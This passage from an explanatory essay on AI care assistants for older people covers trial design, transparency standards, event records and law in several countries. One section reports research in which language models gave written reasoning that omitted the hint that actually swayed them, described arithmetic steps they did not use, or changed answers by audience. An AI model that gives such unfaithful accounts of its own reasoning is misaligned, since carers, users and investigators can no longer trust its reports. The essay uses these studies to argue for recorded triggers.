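*MEMOR-E* describes plans to measure how often caregivers override the robot, how often it raises false alarms, how predictable it is and whether it distresses the user. Caregivers' overrides are worth counting separately from the user's. If a user's daughter often cancels the assistant's alerts, the alarm may be too sensitive. Repeatedly cancelling her mother's refusals is a different problem, because it overrides her mother's own decisions. Satisfaction surveys can't replace these counts, because people may stop complaining as their impairment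 progresses.

Measuring all this could become another form of surveillance. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to serve long-term well-being, responds to the objection that such measurement is noisy, biased and intrusive. It proposes collecting a few signals, with people's consent and privacy built in, and argues that companies otherwise optimise for engagement, which nobody audits. For the woman, this could mean that a researcher asks her about three recent interventions each month and never reads her other conversations.

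### Trials and their size

In one study, an ophthalmologist assessed the same patients as Dora without knowing its decisions. Dora recommended further review for 94 per cent of the patients the ophthalmologist said needed it, and cleared 86 per cent of the rest. In a later review of 1,015 consecutive calls, 742 patients answered and completed the call, and 445 of them then needed no appointment with a clinician. That is 60 per cent of those who completed the call and 44 per cent of everyone Dora rang. In a separate study, 170 patients with an average age of 76 gave Dora a median score of 9 out of 10 when asked whether they would recommend it.

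These figures describe accuracy, workload and acceptance for one routine telephone call. They don't measure whether patients kept more control over their care, and Dora never has to decide whether to act against a refusal.

A trial of the woman's assistant would need a comparison group, because people's health and habits change anyway. It would also need to be large. Suppose that 4 per cent of people like her suffer a serious harm each year that the assistant might avert, and that it halves this to 2 per cent. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance, each group needs about

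(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.04 × 0.96 + 0.02 × 0.98) / (0.04 − 0.02)² ≈ 1,140 people

for a year. The Dutch home trial of fall-detection software began with ten. A trial of that size can reveal that the sensor fails in narrow halls or that people cover it with a tea towel, but it can't show that anybody is safer.

Needless interventions and reversals happen far more often than serious harms, so smaller trials can detect differences in how often they occur. If the person agrees, an assistant could even run a trial in one home. Each evening for two months, it would choose at random whether to mention an untaken tablet once or twice. The person could then see how often the second reminder led them to take a tablet they had forgotten and how often it only annoyed them, and choose the setting themselves.

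## Explaining an intervention and making it open to challenge

The 81-year-old woman can choose between one reminder and two only if she knows that the assistant reminded her, why it did so and how to change the setting. She needs the same information after a call at two in the morning, when she may be frightened, half asleep or unable to follow an answer.

*Notice* means telling someone that the assistant has done something, and *explanation* means telling them why. *Traceability* means keeping a record that someone else can check. *Contestability* means a person can stop the action, reverse it or get someone to reconsider it.

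A system can provide any one of these without the rest. A banner that reads "Payment on hold" gives notice but no reason. A speaker can give a reason that nobody can check. The company may keep a complete log on a server the woman doesn't know about. A good explanation of why the assistant is holding her £1,800 is little use if she can't release the money before the roofer comes back at four. She can still release the money later, but nobody can take back a message to her daughter, so she needs the chance to object before the assistant sends it.

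An explanation may also have to cover the decisions people made about the system. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) separates the visibility of these decisions from the visibility of the system's inner workings. If the woman asks why the assistant rang the monitoring centre, "because you had been on the floor for ten minutes" explains only the workings. She may also want to know who chose ten minutes as the limit.

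### What to tell each person about the call

Suppose the radar detects her fall at 02:07. She refuses help, asks the assistant not to wake her daughter, and refuses help again at 02:12. At 02:17 she is still on the floor, so the assistant rings the monitoring centre under its ten-minute rule, despite her refusals.

| | The woman | Her daughter | An investigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | "I'm ringing the monitoring centre," before the call connects | Nothing that night, and afterwards whatever her mother agrees to | That the assistant made a call against a refusal |
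| Explanation | "You've been on the floor for ten minutes. I haven't rung your daughter." | If her mother agrees, that she fell, how it ended and that she asked not to wake anyone | Which rule required the call, on what readings, and who set the ten minutes |
| Record | A short note the next day, and the full record if she wants it | No access of her own | The full record for that night, with the versions of the software |
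| Challenge | She can tell the centre that she needs nobody, and change the ten minutes later | She can ask her mother to change the rule, or decline to be a contact | A way to require a correction from the maker or the operator |

The woman ruled out waking her daughter, but not telling her later, so the assistant can ask at breakfast whether she wants her daughter to know about the fall. The daughter needs to know in advance that the assistant won't report every fall. Otherwise, when she hears nothing overnight, she will assume her mother didn't fall.

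*Think About the Stakeholders First!* (2022) argues that designers should start with the people who need to understand a system and then choose the technical method. In this case, a designer who started with the log would probably send all three people the same page. The woman couldn't use it while she was on the floor, and her daughter would learn things her mother hadn't agreed to share.

### The levels in IEEE 7001

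The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) has a technical standard on transparency, and *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft. The draft defines transparency as giving someone honest information about the causes of an action, in a form that is meaningful to them. *Explainability* is the part of transparency that non-experts can use.

The draft has five groups of readers: users, the public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each group has its own scale from 0 to 5, and an assessor checks whether the feature that a level requires is there. For robots, the levels for users and investigators are roughly these:

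| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A device that records the surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor readings, user commands and movements |
| 3 | An answer to "Why did you just do that?" | A log that follows an open or industry standard and includes high-level decisions |
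| 4 | An answer to "What would you do if…?" | The reasons for those decisions as well |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools that help investigators visualise the log |

The levels for investigators build on one another, but a robot can meet level 3 for users without meeting level 2. For the public, level 1 requires a machine to identify itself as a machine, and later levels add information about the data it collects. Certifiers start with documents on how the maker tested the system and may eventually get the source code. Lawyers may want proof of an ethical risk assessment, such as one under BS 8611, which *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) calls almost certainly the world's first explicitly ethical standard in robotics.

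Level 4 is probably the most useful to the woman. One of Winfield and colleagues' sample questions is "what would you do if I fell down?" She can ask it in the afternoon, hear about the ten minutes and object before anything happens. They describe levels 3 and 4 as beyond the state of the art in robotics in 2021. Answering such questions is easier for an assistant with written rules, because a program can run the rules on an imagined fall and report the result.

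These user levels don't require the robot to tell her anything unless she asks, or to give her a way to stop it. The scale measures explanation well, but a robot that calls her daughter without telling her could still reach level 4.

Compliance also requires little. A system complies if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so a care robot with only a printed manual would pass. Winfield and colleagues say that a bare claim of compliance would mislead, and that a maker should publish the level for every group. They also cite research in which explanations made people over-confident in a model. The final text appeared in March 2022 as *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (Winfield, Watson and colleagues, 2022). According to *When Industry meets Trustworthy AI* (2024), it covers assisted living robots and chatbots used for medical diagnosis.

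### The ethical black box

Investigators of air accidents rely on flight recorders. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, propose an equivalent for robots that deal with people, and think it irresponsible to deploy such a robot without one. Their draft standard sets out three kinds of record:

- one that identifies the robot, its maker and a responsible person with contact details
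- one that gives the number of stored records and the dates of the oldest and newest
- many operational records, which can hold sensor readings, movements, sound clips, camera frames, typed or spoken commands, replies, and a code for each decision with a reason.

Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so that the recorder can't affect what the robot does. But a robot breaks this one-way rule if it reads its own recorder to answer "Why did you just do that?", a difficulty the researchers mention in a footnote. A separate program that reads a copy of the record and can't send commands to the robot would avoid most of the problem.

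The draft would need some changes before it suited a care assistant. In an operational record, nearly everything except the time and a checksum is optional, including the decision code, and the reason may be blank even when there is a code. A recorder could therefore follow the draft without storing any decisions. The checksum, a short number calculated from the record, reveals accidental damage. But the draft calls for a non-cryptographic checksum, so someone who altered a record could calculate a new one to match.

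The recorder also overwrites its oldest records when it is full. In the draft's example, a camera stores a frame of 307,200 bytes every ten seconds. At 8,640 frames a day, or about 2.65 gigabytes, a 32-gigabyte memory would be full after 12 days. If somebody questioned the night of the fall three weeks later, the frames would be gone. The assistant should copy the records around each intervention to a separate store before the recorder overwrites them.

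### A usable event record

For the call to the monitoring centre, the record might look like this. The entries are invented.

| Field | Entry | What it lets somebody check |
|---|---|---|
| Times | Fall 02:07:00, questions 02:07:08 and 02:12:30, call 02:17:05, answered 02:17:40 | Whether the assistant met its deadlines |
| Sensor readings | Person on the hall floor, moving; sensor working | Whether there was a fall |
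| Her words, and how the software classified them | "I'm all right. Don't wake my daughter": refuses help, refuses daughter | Whether it understood her |
| Rule and version | Ten-minute rule, version 3 | What caused the call |
| Threshold, and who set it | Ten minutes, proposed by the maker, agreed with her in March | Who answers for the setting |
| Options ruled out | Calling her daughter | Whether it respected her refusal |
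| Act and result | Call to the centre; she spoke to the operator | Whether the call got through |
| What the assistant told her | The exact words and the time | Whether she had notice |
| Objection or reversal | She told the operator that she was only resting | Whether anyone listened to her |
| Outcome, entered by a person | Neighbour helped her up at 02:40, no injury | Whether the call was needed |
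| Software versions | Rules, speech recogniser, language model | Whether an update changed its behaviour |
| Access | Everyone who has opened the record | Whether it stayed private |

If the system starts recording only when the assistant intervenes, it will have no record of the worst case, when the assistant misses a fall. It also needs a rolling record that shows at least whether each sensor was working and what it last registered, but this doesn't need to include conversations. A more complete record exposes more about her, so the company should keep her exact words only where they affected an intervention, and delete them after a period that she knows about.

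### When she can't follow or remember the explanation

A correct explanation may still fail, because she doesn't take it in or because it has gone by breakfast. Designers have several partial remedies.

An assistant should explain an intervention in plain words. "You've been on the floor for ten minutes, so I'm ringing the monitoring centre" is better than "prolonged inactivity has triggered escalation". The explanation must still include whom the assistant is calling, why, and what the person can do about it. Upadhyay and colleagues found signs that language models leave out content once a user discloses a disability. This is a reason to use sentences that people with cognitive impairment have tried out in advance, at least for urgent interventions.

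If the assistant explains as it acts, she has little to remember and can still object before the call connects. But pain and fear compete for her attention, so she may take in only one sentence. Good timing doesn't guarantee understanding either, as with the woman in Meng and colleagues' study who obeyed a warning without fully knowing why.

A written summary can partly make up for poor memory. In *A Memory and Organizational Aid Improves Alzheimer Disease Research Consent Capacity* (2010), Rubright, Sankar and colleagues randomly assigned people with Alzheimer's disease to an ordinary research consent procedure, with or without a simple written aid. Psychiatrists who read the interviews without knowing who had received the aid more often judged the people who had it able to consent. Those people also scored higher on understanding, but not on applying the information to themselves or reasoning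 with it. The trial was about consent to join a study, not about explaining a night-time call, but it supports leaving the woman a note on the kitchen table: "You fell last night. The assistant rang the monitoring centre because you were on the floor for ten minutes. Do you want to change that?"

Somebody can also check what she has understood by asking her to explain it in her own words, which clinicians call *teach-back*. "Who did the assistant ring?" is a better question than "Do you understand?" because she can't answer it with a polite yes. It is better to ask in the morning than while she is on the hall floor. If she answers wrongly, someone should explain again, but her objection still counts, since she can hate having strangers rung at night without knowing which rule caused it.

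An event may still affect her after she has forgotten it. In *Feelings Without Memory in Alzheimer Disease*, Guzmán-Vélez, Feinstein and Tranel (2014) showed people with Alzheimer's some film clips that made them sad or happy. The feelings lasted even though they remembered little of the films. If the assistant frightens her in the night, she might unplug the speaker a day later and be unable to say why. Unplugging it would be worth treating as a complaint.

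An *independent advocate* can read the record with her, ask what she minded and object on her behalf. England has a model in section 67 of the Care Act 2014, which requires a council to arrange an advocate for someone who would have substantial difficulty taking part in her own assessment or care planning and has no suitable person to help her. Her daughter may not be suitable if the dispute is over what the assistant tells her daughter. An advocate costs money and can't intervene at 02:17, but could go through the interventions with her every few months. For someone who can no longer follow explanations, an advocate seems more useful than any improvement in wording, because the advocate can notice a bad rule and press for a change.

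### Why the model's own account may be wrong

Suppose a woman asks her smart speaker why it rang the monitoring centre, and the language model replies that it was worried about her. In fact, a ten-minute timer in a separate program triggered the call. A language model produces explanations as it does any other text, by generating a plausible continuation, and nothing ensures that an explanation matches the actual cause.

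Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning includes what influenced its answer by introducing a known influence. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, evidently because of the hint, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1's about 39 per cent.

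In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues traced the internal steps Claude 3.5 Haiku used to add 36 and 59. One set of steps estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model instead described carrying the one, as children learn at school.

Two studies from 2026 suggest which causes an assistant might leave out of its explanation. The four models Kolb tested answered differently about fake bus stops when a ward manager was asking, and the models Upadhyay and colleagues tested changed their answers when a user mentioned a disability. Neither study asked the models to explain the change. But if the woman's assistant became more insistent about the roofer because her profile mentions mild cognitive impairment, it could easily give the price of the roof as its only reason.

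Models' explanations are sometimes right, and the tested models are older than those now in use. But a listener can't tell which explanations are right. An investigator can use an explanation as a lead and check it with a paired test.

Recorded triggers are more reliable because the program that makes the call records the rule as it acts, before anyone asks for a reason. Someone can also rerun the rule with different inputs and find, for example, that the program would not have called if the person had stood up at 02:16. When the person asks why it called, software should fill in a fixed sentence from the record instead of letting the model compose a reason.

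Recording the trigger doesn't fully explain an intervention. If a language model labeled "I'm all right" as a refusal of help, the record contains the person's words and the label but not how the model got from one to the other. Knowing which rule applied also doesn't show that the rule was good. If a model chose the action without a rule, the company should at least keep the model's instructions, input, output and version so that somebody can repeat the run.

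### Duties under European law

The EU's AI Act would apply to the woman's assistant only if its maker also sold it in the EU. Two of the Act's provisions matter whether or not the assistant is high-risk. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned systems that exploit vulnerability due to age or disability to distort someone's behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. Article 50 requires companies to ensure that people know, by the first interaction at the latest, that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. A person with a poor memory may need to be told more than once.

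The AI Act does not list home care itself as a high-risk use, but an assistant can be high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that an outside body must assess before sale. It can also be high-risk if it is used for a purpose listed in Annex III, including deciding on public benefits and services, prioritising emergency calls, and recognising emotions from biometric data such as a voice. So an assistant that only reminds a person to take tablets may not be high-risk. It probably would be if a council used it to decide whether to end that person's carer visits, or if it inferred distress from their tone of voice.

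For high-risk systems, Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires automatic logs, and Article 14 requires human oversight, including the ability to override or stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to keep the logs for at least six months. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role. The EU's Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the purposes in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026).

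Data protection law already applies. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. When such a decision is allowed under a contract or with explicit consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give her view and contest the decision. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the material to a regulator or court, which decides what she may see.

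A call to a monitoring centre might not be significant enough for Article 22 to apply. Holding £1,800 for weeks could be, and ending her care visits almost certainly would be.

### Duties and guidance in the United Kingdom

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the rules on automated decisions in the UK's version of the GDPR. Companies may now make more such decisions if they tell the person, let her comment on and contest the decision, and offer human intervention. Stricter conditions still apply to significant decisions that use health data, as many of a care assistant's would. Mayer Brown's *The Pensions Regulator Sets Out Seven Principles For Trustees' Use Of AI* (2026) reports that draft guidance from the data protection regulator requires human oversight to be "active and meaningful". Oversight by a daughter who approves every hold without reading it would be unlikely to meet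 that standard.

The woman can also ask for her record. National Law Review's *New ICO Guidance on AI-Assisted SARs* explains that Article 15 of the UK GDPR entitles people to a copy of their personal data, and that organisations normally have one month to reply. If she asks for metadata, such as the times attached to an event, the organisation must consider whether it is her personal data and, if so, search for it. She can use this process to get the record of a fall, but it is far too slow for a payment due at four o'clock, so the assistant still needs a built-in way for her to challenge a hold.

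Regulators are still working out how these rules fit assistants that act. *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers* (Malcolm, 2026), written for the Information Commissioner's Office, says that transparency may be hard to achieve if people aren't told about the risks of the permissions they give. The office plans to publish guidance in spring 2027. The Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) notes that an update can change the legal position if it adds a data source or a new action, or reduces human oversight. If the maker updated the woman's fall alarm to hold payments, the maker should reassess the product and ask her again.

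The Department for Education published *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026) jointly with the Department of Health and Social Care on 20 November 2026. It is the government's first guidance on AI across children's and adults' social care in England. The guidance is non-statutory and mainly addresses local authorities, though its principles extend to other care organisations. According to News Anyway, these principles cover governance, accountability, data protection and professional oversight, and the listed uses include summarising case notes, translating and searching case histories. The guidance is therefore more directly useful to a social worker using a transcription tool than to someone deciding when an automated assistant may call for help despite a person's refusal.

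In a pilot in Swindon, a tool cut the average time to write up a care assessment from 4 hours to 1.5, and the conversation itself from 1.5 hours to 30 minutes. Less typing is a clear gain. The shorter conversation may be one too, if the worker no longer stops to take notes, but it also gives the person being assessed less time to mention, for example, that she can't stand the sensor in the hall.

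The Department of Health and Social Care's *Using AI in adult social care* (2026) has given care providers separate guidance since September. It requires a member of staff to review any care plan that AI helped to write. It also describes sensors that alert caregivers, and says the system behind them has "the capability to think independently". That phrase is unhelpful for accountability, because a person or company chose the model and the threshold and may have to explain those choices.

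### Chinese rules on human-like services

China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026, the South China Morning Post reported that month. They concern AI companions more than fall alarms. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 required providers to guide older users to name an emergency contact, and to notify that contact if a danger to life, health or property arose while the person was using the service. It also barred providers from simulating an older user's relatives.

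Companies have to follow the final text, but the draft shows how a duty to protect someone can conflict with that person's refusal. The woman might name her daughter as her contact and then ask the companion not to wake the daughter. Under a rule like the draft's, the provider might have to notify the daughter anyway. It should at least warn the woman of this when she chooses her contact. The ban on simulated relatives would protect her from a speaker that used her late husband's voice to ask her to take her tablets.

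### Who answers for a missed emergency in Korea

South Korea's welfare ministry chose contractors this year for an AI caregiver that would watch over older and disabled people around the clock. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea’s AI care rollout leaves accountability for missed crises unresolved* reports that the ministry counts 3,816,000 people, or 7.5 per cent of the population, as potentially in need of care. The published request for proposals does not specify who would be liable if the system missed warning signs in someone living alone.

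The developer, the service operator, the care workers, the institutions that train them and the local government could each share the blame for a failure. Seo Min-su, who heads the responsible division at the ministry, argues that ethics guidelines can't assign liability uniformly because each failure has a different cause, and that legislation should settle the matter. The ministry plans to issue its guidelines in 2027 and to open a centre in 2028 that monitors performance and errors. Seo expects court precedents to refine the system over time, but that depends on people being able to bring cases.

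Song Moon-sun, a welfare researcher at Kangnam University, thinks it is nearly impossible for an older or disabled person, acting alone, to prove that a complex algorithm is defective. Manufacturers could refuse to disclose their records as trade secrets or blame the user, and local governments could say they only handed out the devices. Song thinks "AI care liability insurance" is worth considering to guarantee manufacturers' responsibility.

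An event record would answer part of the question. Suppose a man lies on his kitchen floor until morning.

| What the record shows | Where to look first |
|---|---|
| Readings typical of a fall, but no alarm | The developer's model or threshold |
| No readings since Tuesday | The operator, who should have noticed a dead sensor |
| An alarm that nobody answered for six hours | The care workers, and whoever decided how many were on duty |
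| An alarm cancelled by a voice command | The speech recogniser, or the rule that let one word cancel it |

This narrows the search but doesn't settle who should pay. For example, the night worker may have been covering 300 homes because the local government would fund only one post. The record is also no help if only the manufacturer can open it, so the contract should give the person, or someone acting for him, the right to a copy.

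Procurement is a good time to settle these matters. English guidelines on commissioning telecare, published on 8 October and described by Korea JoongAng Daily, recommend setting out each party's role in handling failures from the bidding stage. Suppliers are also expected to look for faults and alert care providers. A dead sensor is the same problem with or without AI, though the guidelines were not written with AI in mind. Buyers should also read the small print. A lawyer writing on Mondaq describes a chatbot for carers, apparently used by central government and numerous councils, whose privacy notice prominently disclaimed all responsibility for its advice.

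The EU has dealt with the burden of proof more directly. Its new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. It can also presume a defect if the claimant has shown that one is likely but technical complexity makes proving it excessively difficult. Under such a rule, the family of the man on the kitchen floor would not have to explain the algorithm, and a manufacturer that had kept no record would find it harder to defend itself.
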